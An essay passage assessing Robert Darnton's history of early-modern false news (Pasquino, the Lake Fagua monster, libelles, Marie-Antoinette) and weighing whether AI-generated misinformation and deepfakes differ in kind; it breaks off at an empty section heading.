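# Robert Darnton's "The True History of Fake News" as a precedent for AI-generated misinformation

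## What Darnton's essay says and how early false news was made

*The True History of Fake News*, a short essay by the American historian Robert Darnton, appeared in The New York Review of Books on 13 February 2017. Donald Trump had been president for less than a month, and his adviser Kellyanne Conway had defended a ban on travellers from seven Muslim countries by citing a massacre in Kentucky that never took place. Darnton begins with this example and argues that such inventions are not rare, and that most periods of history, back to antiquity, had an equivalent of today's "poisonous, bite-size texts and tweets". Most of the essay is made up of examples, from sixth-century Byzantium to Paris just before the Revolution of 1789.

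Darnton, born in 1939, was a reporter for the New York Times in 1964 and 1965, according to his Harvard curriculum vitae. He then taught history at Princeton and later directed Harvard's libraries. He became known for his studies of the French book trade, especially the illegal trade, and the essay's discussion of Paris draws on his own work in the police archives. The essay gives Byzantium and Rome only a sentence or two each.

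The essay does not discuss artificial intelligence, but people cite its examples in arguments about AI. Those arguments need more exact terms than "fake news". Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation intended to deceive. Synthetic media are AI-generated text, images, audio or video, and a deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.

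### Secret history and a talking statue

Procopius, the oldest of Darnton's examples, is an odd fit for a history of fake news. He praised the Emperor Justinian in his official histories but smeared him in the Anecdota. He kept that work secret until his death, so it can hardly have misled anyone while it was news.

U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *A (Non-USIH) Intellectual Historian On The History Of Blogging* (2010) reprints passages from an earlier piece in which Darnton explains that "anecdote" once meant nearly the opposite of what it means now. In the eighteenth century, it meant an episode from the private life of an important person that had really happened but that nobody could publish openly. Dictionaries of the time traced the idea to Procopius. A reader in 1770 therefore had some reason to expect an "anecdote" to be a suppressed truth, which was useful to anyone selling invented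 ones.

In Rome, people posted satirical verses, called pasquinades, on Pasquino, a mutilated ancient statue near the Piazza Navona. Faini (2017), in *E poi in Roma ognuno è Aretino*, describes how the custom worked. Every year on 25 April, the feast of St Mark, people dressed the statue as a mythological figure, and poets wrote verses about the costume in Latin and Italian. These verses circulated in manuscript and in print. Others attached anonymous attacks on the powerful to the statue. A poet who wrote as Pasquino claimed to speak for the people of Rome and had some protection from those he insulted.

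Pietro Aretino, a Tuscan poet who reached Rome around 1516, used the mask differently, repeatedly working his own name into the verses as a kind of advertisement. After Pope Leo X died in December 1521, according to Darnton, Aretino tried to manipulate the election of his successor with wicked sonnets about every candidate except the favourite of his Medici patrons. He was partly after money and office. In one sonnet from the conclave, printed by Faini, he suggests that the cardinals make him a papal chamberlain and threatens to say a few more words about them if they do not.

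The campaign failed to elect the Medici candidate, Cardinal Giulio de' Medici. In January 1522 the cardinals instead chose Adrian of Utrecht, a former tutor of the Emperor Charles V who was then in Spain. *Un pape « fatto per necessitade »* (Lastraioli, 2013) describes the many insulting verses that followed. Most Romans had never heard of the new Pope Adrian VI, so the satirists first attacked the cardinals who had chosen him and used stock jokes about Germans and drink against Adrian himself. Once he arrived, they had better material in his plain habits and indifference to the arts. The verses seem to have done a good deal to shape his reputation. Italian historians later repeated the charges in milder form, and the picture of a lonely, ignorant pope lasted for centuries.

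Darnton is also more certain about who wrote the pasquinades than the evidence allows. Faini points out that scholars can confidently attribute only a few to Aretino. When Vittorio Rossi published a set from the conclave in 1891, the leading specialists could not agree which were Aretino's, and even Aretino's close associates had trouble telling. One of the sonnets has the line "In Rome everyone is Aretino". It is also unclear whether these poems were news, or whether they were false. Darnton calls most of what pasquinades spread "fake", but a verse that calls a cardinal greedy is an insult, and may be fair. Celio Secondo Curione, who published an anthology of pasquinades in 1544, saw Pasquino as a public censor of morals.

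### The monster of Lake Fagua

A canard was a cheap printed broadside sold in the streets of Paris, often with an invented story and an engraving. Buyers paid for it, so it needed no patron. Darnton writes that the genre began in the seventeenth century and lasted two hundred years. His example is a best-seller of the 1780s about a monster supposedly captured in Chile and on its way to Spain.

Futility Closet's *In Other News* (2026) reproduces an English text of the story, credited to the Courier de l'Europe of 22 and 29 October 1784. The monster is eleven feet long, with a man's face, twenty-four-inch horns, bat's wings and two tails, one for seizing prey and one for killing it. Hunters caught it in nets. It eats an ox, a cow or a bull every day, with three or four pigs. Because no ship could carry enough cattle for the voyage round Cape Horn, the viceroy is marching it overland to the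 Gulf of Honduras, from where it will sail to Havana and eventually Cadiz. The geography is confused, with the lake in Santa Fe, Peru and Chile at once, but the measurements and the feeding problem are just the details a sceptical reader might have asked about, and a great many people apparently believed the story.

Paris print sellers thought the monster would sell, and each changed the picture and the wording a little. Stanford Libraries' *Le Monstre a été trouvé au royaume de Santa Fée au Perou* is a 1784 version by the engraver Louis Alexandre Boutelou. A dealer named Bevallet sold *Monstre qui a été pris dans le Lac de Fagua* in the same year, and the widow de la Gardette was still selling an *Animal amphibie* some time between 1785 and 1788. A copy in Munich, *HARPIE, Monstre vivant*, has the imprint of another Paris shop.

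In Darnton's account, the canard began as a hoax for the credulous. During the Revolution, engravers put Marie-Antoinette's face on the old copper plates and turned the canard into deliberate political propaganda, which he thinks fed the hatred of the queen. Not all specialists accept that order. Musée de la Révolution française's *La caricature révolutionnaire* traces the monster to a court intrigue by the comte de Provence, the king's brother, whose pamphlet presented the queen as a monster well before the Revolution. A library record on Europeana for the pamphlet, *Description historique d'un monstre symbolique*, dates it to 1784, marks it as a satire and places its origin in Paris, although the title page gives Santa Fe. The title credits the capture to Francisco Xaveiro de Meunrios. "Meunrios" is an anagram of "Monsieur", the court title of the king's eldest brother, and Xavier was one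 of Provence's names. Provence may have been hinting that he was the author, or someone else may have been mocking him.

Curators at The Phoebus Foundation, which holds the picture *Mere-Monster of Tagua Tagua* (about 1784), also interpret the creature as political propaganda. Tascón (2023) is less sure in *El monstruo de Tagua Tagua*. He calls the origin murky, mentions a sheet in the National Museum of Colombia that may be the source of the image, and treats the version with the queen's face as a later French satire. The broadside text describes a monster with a man's face and expresses the hope that hunters will catch the female too. Perhaps the most likely reading is that two groups bought the same print in 1784, a small one that knew the court joke and a large one that wanted to see a monster. Library catalogues now list these prints under Marie-Antoinette, which is weak evidence of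 what people in the street saw in them.

The detail about the old copper plates is doubtful as well. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *Caricature Showing Marie Antoinette as a Dragon* is on a sheet of 11.7 by 9.8 centimetres, while Boutelou's print measures about 23 by 31, so the smaller picture needed its own plate. The newsletter Strange and Wondrous describes a circular print of 1789 in which the queen, as a harpy, tears up the Declaration of the Rights of Man, and this is a new design too. Some engraver may still have retouched an old plate, but in these cases the artists reused the idea and redrew the picture. Tascón, who curated an exhibition on fake news in 2023, briefly compares this with generative AI, saying that an engraver who needed a bearded, male monster had to draw the beard, which was much harder than it is now.

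### Paragraphs in London

Darnton thinks the production of false and half-false news peaked in eighteenth-century London, where newspapers had begun to reach a broad public. In 1788 the city had ten dailies, eight papers that came out three times a week and nine weeklies. They printed news in single paragraphs, each a complete item unrelated to the one above it. They had no headlines or bylines and did not clearly separate news from advertisements.

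The paragraph men who supplied these items listened in coffee houses, scribbled a few sentences on a scrap of paper and took it to a printer-publisher, who often set it in the next free space in the column. Some were paid, while others wanted only to help or hurt a politician, a play or a book. Darnton describes no one checking whether an item was true before it was set in type.

The Morning Post, which the Reverend Henry Bate founded in 1772, consisted largely of such items. On 13 December 1784, less than two months after the monster reached the papers, it reported that "The Gallic Queen is partial to the English", and that she had been keeping a certain "Mr. W—-" in Paris. After a sentence or two of accusation, the item describes the man's carriages, liveries and table, which a traveller might have seen but which would prove nothing about the queen. The dash in the name let readers guess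 who he was and presumably made the item harder to sue over. Bate, known as "Reverend Bruiser", later founded a rival scandal sheet, and another clergyman, William Jackson, known as "Dr. Viper", replaced him at the Post.

### Handwritten news in Paris

Nobody could legally print such things in France before 1789. The crown treated politics as the king's private business and employed nearly two hundred censors, and Paris had no daily newspaper until 1777. *An Early Information Society* (2000), Darnton's presidential address to the American Historical Association, describes what Parisians did instead in far more detail than the later essay.

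Parisians who wanted news went to the Tree of Cracow, a large chestnut in the gardens of the Palais-Royal. Nouvellistes gathered under it to pass on reports by word of mouth, which they claimed came from a private letter, an indiscreet servant or a remark overheard at Versailles. Foreign diplomats allegedly sent agents there to plant stories. Parisians knew the reports could be unreliable. The name of the tree suggested the verb *craquer*, to tell dubious stories, and in a satirical print of about 1742 the figure of Truth pulls a rope to make the tree go "crack" at every falsehood.

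To get news more reliable than hearsay, twenty-nine well-connected people met every week in the apartment of a Mme Doublet. There they reportedly found two registers on a desk, one for news that seemed reliable and one for gossip. A servant had made the first entries after going from house to house to ask what was new. The guests added what they knew and reviewed the entries, and copyists then wrote out the final version for Mme Doublet's friends. A lackey of one of those friends began selling copies, and provincial subscribers paid six livres a month. His copyists set up their own shops, and by 1750 several editions of the newsletter were circulating in Paris and the provinces. These handwritten gazettes were called nouvelles à la main, and copying them had become a small industry three centuries after Gutenberg.

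The 2017 essay includes the scribblers but omits the two registers. The omission matters somewhat, because the registers show readers sorting reliable reports from doubtful ones within the trade that Darnton presents as a forerunner of fake news. Clandestine gazettes could also be fairly tame. In a footnote to the address, Darnton concluded that the newsletters of 1745 to 1752 that survive in the French national library contain little the censors would have stopped.

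The clearest example of how an item travelled is in the version of the address that The New York Review of Books printed. Louis XV liked to make his own coffee, and one day in 1773 it boiled over while his mistress, Mme du Barry, was in the room. She called him "France" and told him, in coarse language, that his coffee was escaping. Courtiers spread the story to show that she was still in favour. It became a general rumour in Paris, then an entry in a handwritten gazette, and finally a passage in a printed biography of du Barry that went through many editions. The book cites the gazette, which cites the courtiers. By the time it reached the biography, the story had a date and a documentary source, but nobody seems to have checked it, and the courtiers who started it stood to benefit if people believed it.

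Darnton says that the nouvelliste Pidansat de Mairobert pieced that book together from scraps of paper he carried in his pockets and sleeves. In cafés he would read one aloud or swap it for somebody else's, as men like him treated news as something to trade.

### "Half of this article is true"

Mairobert's biography was a libelle, a slanderous pamphlet or book about the private lives of the powerful. Darnton uses the word throughout his books but not in the 2017 essay, even though the essay's last example, *Le Gazetier cuirassé* (The Iron-Plated Gazetteer), is one of the best-known libelles. According to a review of Darnton's *The Devil in the Holy Water* in The New York Review of Books, Charles Théveneau de Morande, a former cavalry officer, fled the Paris police in 1770, settled in London, and published *Le Gazetier cuirassé* there in 1771. The book made him a fortune even before he turned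 to blackmail.

Morande wrote in single-sentence items. One reports that a parish priest has been caught in the act with the deaconess of the Ladies of Charity, and adds that this does them credit, since both are in their eighties. Another, which The Rumpus' *The Return of Dr. Viper and Reverend Bruiser* (2010) quotes from Darnton, announces that the governor of the military school is to marry and will have six aides-de-camp perform his conjugal duties. No one could have taken that as a report, but Morande also had old friends in Paris who fed him real gossip. He mixed it with his inventions in an apparently serious attack on the "ministerial despotism" of Louis XV's government. He disguised many of the names, and keys to the code circulated separately. The Nation's *To Curse and Fume* likens the book to a modern crossword. Voltaire, whom the book mocked as a sodomite, called it "a satanic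 work". Such books had a large market, and five of the top twelve titles on Darnton's reconstructed list of prerevolutionary best-sellers were libelles.

Morande attached a footnote to one scandalous item, saying that half of the article was true. Darnton ends his essay with this footnote and remarks that it was up to the reader to decide which half. The footnote is a good joke and clever salesmanship, because it let Morande vouch for the scandal without committing himself to any one sentence. Darnton thinks that sophisticated readers knew not to take such items literally, but he does not say how other readers took them.

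Darnton offers no remedy either. He describes the police searching waistcoat pockets at the Bastille, but does not ask whether they achieved anything or what a reader in 2017 should do.

The larger difficulty is that Darnton puts so much under one heading. He describes the London news as "fake, semi-false, and true but compromising", and the last of these is not misinformation. He even includes a scoop of early 2017 in the Paris weekly *Le Canard enchaîné*, about the salary that the presidential candidate François Fillon had arranged for his wife, although Fillon admitted having hired her. The paragraph about Mr. W—- was disinformation if its author made it up, but the coffee story may well be accurate, and Aretino's sonnets are mostly insult. It is not hard to find an equivalent for a category this wide in most periods. There is good evidence, though, for the narrower point that the examples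 share a form. Nearly all are short, concern well-known people and were easy to copy, and it was usually difficult to find out who had started them.

Darnton had been comparing eighteenth-century news with modern media for years before anyone blamed fake news for an election. In his 2000 address, he disputed the idea that the internet had opened an unprecedented "information age", arguing that every age was an age of information. In March 2010, in the post "Blogging, Now and Then", he described the anecdotes of old Paris as the "early-modern equivalent of a blogosphere". The Library of Congress's *250 Years of Blogging* (2010) reports a talk he gave that October, in which the paragraphs of the London and Paris press were "much like tweets". He kept updating the modern side of the comparison while using much the same eighteenth-century material.

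Darnton was more careful in 2010 than in 2017. Near the end of the post, he wrote "I don't believe that history teaches lessons", at least not lessons that anyone can apply directly (quoted in The Paper Trail's *Robert Darnton on blogging*, 2010). Instead, he asked whether blogs were disrupting politics as libelles had done in France. Tim Lacy, who posted the long extracts on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, answered that most blogs did not deal in secrets and that their variety made the comparison "tentative at best". Lacy had a point, since the blogs Darnton named were mainly gossip sheets and partisan sites, the kinds of blog most like a libelle.

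## Did false news change events? The evidence from France

In his 2017 essay in The New York Review of Books, Darnton credits false news with two serious political effects in France. "Mendacious rumors", many of them in songs and poems, led to the fall of the comte de Maurepas, a minister of Louis XV, in April 1749. Slander against Marie-Antoinette fed the hatred that led to her execution in 1793. Anyone who cites the essay as a warning relies on claims like these, because false stories that had no effect would be little more than a curiosity.

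### A song about white flowers

Maurepas ran the navy and the royal household, and he collected songs. Parisians regularly put new words about current events to tunes that everyone knew, so even people who could not read could learn the songs and pass them on. Maurepas entertained Louis XV with the latest ones, especially those against his rivals but also some against himself. On 24 April 1749 Louis dismissed him and sent him into exile. According to Darnton, the people who discussed the reason in letters and diaries all said it was a song.

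The song's four lines tell "Iris" that she enchants everyone and strews flowers in their path, but that the flowers are white. People at Versailles knew that Iris was Mme de Pompadour, the king's mistress, and that she had given white hyacinths to the three other guests at a private dinner: the king, her cousin and Maurepas. They also knew that *fleurs blanches* ("white flowers") could mean a discharge associated with venereal disease. Of the diners, only Maurepas seemed likely to have written the verse and leaked it.

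This episode is odd evidence for the power of false news. Darnton does not show that the insinuation was false, and it hardly mattered whether the public believed it. The king and his mistress had been at the dinner and were presumably enraged by the insult and the leak. The belief that Maurepas had written the song ruined him, though nobody proved that he had. Darnton wrote in 2000 that the song had this effect "whether or not he had actually composed" it.

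A quarrel at court also lay behind the song. Maurepas's rival, the comte d'Argenson, was minister of war and an ally of Pompadour, whose position was not yet secure. Some Parisians thought that Maurepas had been organising a campaign of songs to persuade the king to give her up and so win back his subjects' respect. In a contemporary description of such a campaign, quoted by Darnton, a courtier put scandal into rhyme and had servants spread it as far as the markets, where artisans picked it up. Noblemen then went to the king's rooms and whispered, "This is what is circulating among the common people in Paris." Jean-Charles-Pierre Lenoir, who later ran the Paris police, recalled in his memoirs that many satirical songs and libelles had started with ministers and court factions (Milliot, 2012, *De la Cour à « la rue »*). If this is right, courtiers used the public mainly as a threat against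 one another.

The songs did reach the city, and they continued after Maurepas had gone, perhaps because his supporters wanted to show that he had not been responsible for them. D'Argenson ordered the police to find the author of an ode that called the king a monster. A spy earned twelve louis d'or, nearly a year's wages for a labourer, with a two-sentence tip about a man who had a copy. The police arrested a medical student, François Bonis, who named a priest, who named another priest, and so on until the Bastille held fourteen prisoners. They never found the author, but they found six songs and poems passing between students, priests and clerks, most of them in their early twenties. A professor at the University of Paris had dictated two of the poems to his students from memory. The most popular of the six, which begins by calling Pompadour a "bastard strumpet", survives in nine versions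 of six to twenty-three verses.

The police files are unusually good evidence of how verses circulated, but we can learn little from them about why Maurepas was dismissed. The arrests took place in July, more than two months later. The ode was a response to the dismissal, according to the review of Darnton's *Poetry and the Police* in The New York Review of Books. The files also concern a fairly narrow group. Milliot points out that the Fourteen were educated people, trained to memorise texts, and that it remains hard to know what ordinary Parisians thought of the songs.

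As evidence of a wider effect, Darnton argues that by 1750 public talk had turned decisively against the king. He studied police reports of 179 conversations in 29 cafés between 1726 and 1729, found them friendly to the monarchy, and compared them with some very hostile remarks from 1749. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the early reports are mostly spies' notes of casual talk, while many of the later remarks come from files on people accused of speaking ill of the government. Those files would tend to leave out favorable remarks, since, as Darnton says, the police did not arrest anyone for praising Versailles.

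The mood probably did darken, but much of what people complained and sang about was true. The king had accepted a peace that gave back his conquests, imposed a new tax, and expelled Charles Edward Stuart, the exiled claimant to the British throne, whom many Parisians admired.

### The pamphlets in the Bastille

The claim about Marie-Antoinette begins with the print of the Chilean monster. Engravers later gave the monster her face. Darnton writes that the print's impact "cannot be measured" and, in the same sentence, that it "certainly contributed" to the hatred of the queen. Both could be true, since a historian can know that something had an effect without knowing how large it was. But that requires some sign of an effect, such as a diarist who thought worse of the queen after seeing the print, and Darnton gives none. "Certainly" would be easier to defend if he had been writing about all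 the attacks on the queen together.

Simon Burrows, then a historian at Leeds, disputes how many of those attacks anyone could have read before the Revolution. He and Darnton had already disagreed about the people who wrote libelles. In his early work, from 1968 on, Darnton described them as failed authors, shut out of pensions and academies, who turned to spying and pornography and whose resentment helped to destroy the regime. In *The innocence of Jacques-Pierre Brissot*, Burrows (2003) examined the papers of Brissot, a future revolutionary leader and one of Darnton's main examples. He concluded that Brissot had compromising links to the police and to pornographers but was neither a spy nor a pornographer himself. Burrows reports that by then Darnton no longer gave the writers' resentment a major role and treated them and the Enlightenment philosophers as parts of one movement.

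In *Blackmail, Scandal, and Revolution* (2006), Burrows examined how many copies of the pamphlets survive in libraries and where the copies in French archives came from. A pamphlet that sold widely should have left copies in many places, while one that the government seized should survive mainly in the government's own stock. He concluded that attacks on living monarchs and their consorts were "almost unobtainable prior to 1789", as the publisher's summary on IndiePubs puts it. French agents had bought up or impounded the pamphlets against the queen, and the government had locked copies in the Bastille.

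This material came out when the crowd took the fortress on 14 July 1789. Accounts differ on how much there was. History News Network's *Libelled or a libertine?*, which carries an Independent report on Burrows's research, mentions a few copies, while the review of *The Devil in the Holy Water* in The New York Review of Books describes whole print runs in the cellars. The difference may not matter much, because a printer needed only one copy to produce a new edition. Pierre Manuel, a former hack and police spy, gained access to the Bastille and police archives through a post in the new city government. He published about seven volumes of revelations from them in 1789 and 1790.

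The older view of these pamphlets persists. The Center for History and New Media's *Historical Essays on the Life of Marie–Antoinette, of Austria (1783)* presents one of the best known, in which the queen is as debauched as Mme du Barry. In its introduction, the Center says that censors suppressed the first edition immediately in 1783, but that secret reprints followed and perhaps 20,000 copies were circulating by 1789. It gives no source for that figure, and the edition it translates is dated 1789, which is about when copies should have become common if Burrows is right.

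Burrows's evidence has limits too. He offered his conclusion as a hypothesis. Owners may have destroyed pamphlets that were dangerous to keep, although the same danger applied to libelles about Louis XV, which sold very well. He also cannot rule out that the stories spread by word of mouth. Rumours about the queen's lovers circulated at court long before 1789, often because one faction wanted to weaken another. According to the review of Darnton's *The Revolutionary Temper* in *The New York Review of Books*, Darnton found that two of the police inspectors responsible for suppressing libels against the queen had helped to publish them.

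Darnton and Burrows, however, are closer on the dates than their dispute suggests. In a passage quoted in monochrom's *French dissing, the scandalous literature that liberated a country* (2010), Darnton places the "avalanche of defamation" that overwhelmed the queen between 1789 and her execution. His 2000 list of the fifteen best-selling forbidden books from the two decades before the Revolution includes no title that names her. The highest-ranked libelle on that list, the life of du Barry, is dated 1775, the year after Louis XV died.

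### Three claims about slander

The evidence is very different for three claims that are easily confused: that slander caused the Revolution of 1789, that it fed hatred of the queen afterwards, and that it caused her death.

Darnton's argument about 1789 extends beyond the queen. The law banned books on recent politics, so readers who wanted to understand the current reign had to rely on libelles. These books repeated much the same story of a depraved court, ministers who deceived the king, and ordinary people who suffered for it. Darnton thinks that readers fitted each new event into this story and so saw the crisis of 1787–88 as another case of despotism. In *The Devil in the Holy Water* he develops this into a study of slander from Louis XIV to Napoleon and maintains that libelles did much to shape opinion before 1789. Ministers put effort into hunting down the writers, which is some evidence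 that they thought so too.

False news is supposed to have caused what historians call desacralisation, meaning that people stopped seeing the king as a sacred figure. Darnton's best example, though, arose from a real event rather than a slander. French kings were believed to cure scrofula, a disease of the lymph glands, by touch, and Louis XV touched more than 2,000 sufferers after his coronation in 1722. To perform the ritual he had to confess and take Communion, but his confessors would not admit him to Communion unless he gave up his mistresses. From about 1738 he refused to give them up, and the ceremony stopped. Some Parisians concluded that he had lost his sacred power. Darnton adds that his own conclusion, that Louis had "lost the royal touch", is "much too dramatic", since the process was slow and uneven.

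A review of *The Devil in the Holy Water* in The New York Review of Books questions whether libelles did so much damage. It is uncertain how many people had ever believed in divine right. Slander as fierce as Morande's had circulated during the civil war of the mid-seventeenth century and again under Pompadour, and no revolution followed. Readers could also find plenty of criticism of the court in works without slander. And communities across France competed to praise the king in the petitions they drew up for the Estates General in 1789, which are the nearest thing to a survey of opinion.

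The petitions are probably weaker evidence than they seem, since people asking a king for help have reason to be polite. But the National Assembly was no longer asking for favours when it abolished most noble privileges in August 1789, and it still proclaimed Louis XVI "Restorer of French Liberty". Even the radicals of that year wanted a constitutional monarchy.

Darnton has since restated his argument, apparently without answering Burrows's evidence about copies in detail. In *The Revolutionary Temper*, he writes that hatred of the queen "compounded the desacralization" that weakened the crown. The book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls the link between the underground news and the outbreak of revolution "tenuous", and attributes the outbreak mainly to the failure of those in power to agree on taxes and authority. The reviewer also cites Timothy Tackett's study of a lawyer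 who showed no animosity towards the queen before 1789. This is only one man, but evidence about any individual is rare in this debate. In *Paris, une société de l'information, et l'avènement de la Révolution française*, Darnton (2024) makes the much more plausible claim that the media were only one of many things that undermined the old regime.

Burrows's dating therefore weakens the claim about 1789 most. Pamphlets that almost nobody could get before July of that year cannot have turned the public against the monarchy, though libelles about Louis XV might have. Burrows thinks those libelles are better understood as moves in contests between ministers, and the Maurepas affair fits this reading well.

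His dating does far less to weaken the claim that slander fed hatred of the queen after 1789. If anything, it supports that claim, because the pamphlets became available just as censorship collapsed and her enemies had most use for them. But it is hard to tell cause from effect, since printers also supply what people already want to read. By then the queen had spent lavishly while the state was nearly bankrupt, and many citizens rightly regarded her as an enemy of the Revolution. The pamphlets probably made this hostility more sexual and more personal, but it is much harder to say how many people would have liked her without them.

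The one direct link between slander and Marie Antoinette's death is her trial in 1793, where she was accused of molesting her son in prison. Stories like those in the pamphlets had reached the courtroom. But the Convention had already sent Louis XVI to the guillotine that January, even though his private life had given slanderers much less to work with. The revolutionaries clearly did not need sexual slander to execute a monarch. It may have made the queen's execution easier to carry out, and Darnton's "contributed" is defensible in that sense, but his essay gives no evidence that she would otherwise have lived.

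### What readers believed

All of this depends on how people took what they read and heard, and Darnton's position on that is awkward. He says that such news could "whip up public opinion" but that sophisticated readers knew better than to take it literally. In the 2024 lecture he adds that nothing indicates that the common people had access to the handwritten gazettes. If so, the gazettes' readers were often the people best able to discount them, although songs and rumours spread much more widely.

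Slander may work even when readers don't believe it. A reader could doubt every story about du Barry and still come to see the king as a ridiculous old man. This is roughly what Darnton means when he calls the libelles a kind of folklore, but he has little direct evidence for it. "I don't know how the readers read those books", he said in 2000. For *The Devil in the Holy Water* he searched marginal notes, police reports and descriptions of the book trade, and according to The Nation he also found a good deal of reading for fun, including word puzzles with no political purpose. Morande had warned readers at the start of *Le Gazetier cuirassé* that some of his items were obviously false.

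The spread of the verses of 1749 does not prove that readers agreed with them, because people also pass on things they disapprove of or doubt. A hostile biographer of Louis XV, whose book was a best-seller in the 1780s, argued that the public had hunted out the verses, learned them by heart and passed them on, which "proved that the readers adopted the sentiments of the poet". But Bonis, who was in the Bastille and had every reason to make the scene sound innocent, told the police that he had copied the ode against the king from a priest. By his account, the priest complained that someone had been wicked enough to write such a thing, then pulled out the poem to show him.

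Darnton uses the café reports mainly to show what people talked about, but they are perhaps also the best evidence of how people judged what they heard. When a rumour went round the Café de Foy in the 1720s that the young king had taken a mistress, one man said he found it hard to believe while Cardinal de Fleury was in charge. Others there heard that the finance minister was about to fall and dismissed it as the sort of thing heard in songs. Parisians could be just as sceptical of official news. After the battle of Lawfeld in July 1747, Louis XV announced a glorious victory. Dutch newspapers and letters from the army then revealed that the French had lost 10,000 men to the enemy's 4,000, and police spies heard people in cafés say that France had won the battlefield and the enemy had won the battle.

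False rumours could still move crowds, though Darnton's 2017 essay leaves out the clearest cases. His 2024 lecture describes one of them, the bread riots of May 1775, when people believed that speculators, and perhaps the king, were hoarding grain to starve them. This belief surely mattered, but a loaf that Parisians thought should cost 8 sous was selling for 14, and people might well have rioted without the rumour.

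The case of the stolen children is stronger. In 1749 the police received orders to clear street children from Paris, and a story spread that the police were draining the children's blood to make a bath for a sick prince. On 23 May 1750 a crowd chased a policeman down the rue Saint-Honoré, killed him and left his body outside the house of the police chief, who escaped through the back door. The rioters controlled the city for several hours. The story about the blood was false, but the police really were seizing the sons of artisans and shopkeepers, and often released them only for a ransom.

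## Is AI-generated misinformation old or new in kind?

Almost everyone who writes about AI and misinformation accepts that lying is old. They disagree about whether AI only makes false news cheaper, faster and more plentiful, or makes it new in kind, meaning that it works so differently that past experience is no longer a useful guide. The answer does not settle how worried anyone should be, because a change in degree can still do a lot of damage.

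### Print, slander and large models

Tascón, the exhibition curator who compared the monster of Lake Fagua with generative AI, was using one of Darnton's own examples. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, drew on the same history when she spoke to film-makers and writers in Los Angeles. According to the John Templeton Foundation, which supported the event, she said that printing had helped to spread scandal and propaganda as well as the Reformation and the Enlightenment, and that the early world of pamphlets was full of rumour and "libelous pornography", including stories about Marie-Antoinette. The foundation's account does not mention Darnton. Her point depends only on the slanders having existed, not on their having brought down the monarchy, so Burrows's evidence about when people could buy them does not affect it.

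Gopnik's talk rests on the argument of *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a paper she and three colleagues published in Science (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). They argue that large models are a means for people to use information that other people have accumulated, as writing, print and internet search are, and that it is a mistake to think of them mainly as intelligent agents. They include markets and bureaucracies among these technologies because a price or an official statistic also compresses a lot of knowledge into something usable, and loses part of it. All these technologies, they write, "provoked justified concerns about the spread of misinformation".

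The category is broad enough to include print and bureaucracy, which affected false news in very different ways, so placing language models in it helps more in choosing what to study than in predicting what will happen. The comparison with print also works best for a machine that copies and recombines. Gopnik told her audience that Socrates distrusted books because readers could not question them or have a dialogue with them, which users can do with a chatbot.

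In *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, the philosopher Habgood-Coote (2023) extends the case for continuity from text to images. He argues that people have manipulated recordings for as long as they have made them, and that writers who call deepfakes unprecedented have forgotten the history of photography. He opens by quoting the historian C.L.R. James, who wrote in 1938 that modern propagandists surpass their ancestors "only in system and organization".

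The argument for continuity that is easiest to test relies on how people use media now more than on history. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that misinformation was already easy to make and find before generative AI, yet the average internet user consumes very little of it. A small and very active group, often strong partisans or people with low trust in institutions, consumes most of it. If these people can already find all they want, a larger supply will not change much, and faster production gives nobody more time to read. Better-made fakes would also change little, since most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see them. Reliable content is also so much more common that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance.

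They drew mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies, as they acknowledge. They also assumed that misinformation arrives as a post, an article or a video that competes for attention. In a footnote, they considered chatbots that might befriend people and then feed them falsehoods, but set the idea aside as entirely speculative. Researchers have since tested how well chatbots persuade people, in experiments with tens of thousands of participants.

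### What a recording used to prove

The American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, in *Deep Fakes* (2019), grant that harmful lies are nothing new but argue that deepfakes have greatly increased the power to distort reality. They also named the liar's dividend, the benefit a liar gains when people know that fakes exist and so doubt genuine evidence. A politician caught on tape can say the tape is a deepfake, and the claim becomes more believable as the public learns more about deepfakes.

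Simon, Altay and Mercier answer that this tactic does not depend on AI. Donald Trump was already questioning the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape in 2017, and they think a denial's success depends more on partisanship and existing trust in the politician than on the technology. They are probably right that AI did not create the tactic, but it is useful only where people otherwise trust recordings. A minister whom a London newspaper accused in 1788 could simply deny the story, because an anonymous paragraph was not proof of anything.

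The philosopher Regina Rini has tried to explain why recordings had this special standing. In Habgood-Coote's account of her argument, someone who watches a video learns what happened much as an eyewitness does, without relying on the honesty of whoever held the camera. Video can therefore act as a backstop for testimony, because people can check a witness's story against it, and witnesses who know that a recording may exist have a reason to tell the truth. Once a video might be a deepfake, the viewer has to trust the person who made it or guess how likely it is to be fake. The video then becomes something like one more witness, and in Rini's view it can no longer provide an independent check on the others. That would be a change in kind, whereas the philosopher Don Fallis thinks that deepfakes only reduce the amount of information a video carries, which is a change of degree.

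Habgood-Coote replies that video never worked the way Rini describes. He cites Dominic Lopes's observation that digital manipulation of photographs had been easy for years without catastrophe, because people who rely on photographs as evidence treat manipulation as unprofessional and punish it. He also takes the point from Sandy Goldberg's work on instruments that someone reading a thermometer is not trusting any particular person, but does depend on people having designed and maintained it properly. On this view, viewers always depended on a practice with rules, which a deceptive deepfake breaks just as a doctored photograph did. Habgood-Coote also doubts that testimony needs an independent backstop, since people can check one witness against another.

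This seems a good answer for newspapers and courts, but it is less reassuring about a clip from a stranger's account, where there may be nobody enforcing any rules. Habgood-Coote also accepts that deceptive deepfakes lower the standing of what people learn from video.

Boutelou's print of the monster was an engraver's claim that such a creature existed. Nobody in 1784 had recordings to check such claims against, so a buyer could compare the print only with other prints and with the newspapers. If Rini is right, deepfakes are new in kind compared with the 1990s, but they make video more like an engraving as evidence. Eighteenth-century experience would then be a better guide now than it was thirty years ago.

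Deepfakes may be harder to recognise than old fakes, though. Researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. So a person who asks a chatbot whether a picture is real may not get a useful answer.

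### Cost, volume and speed

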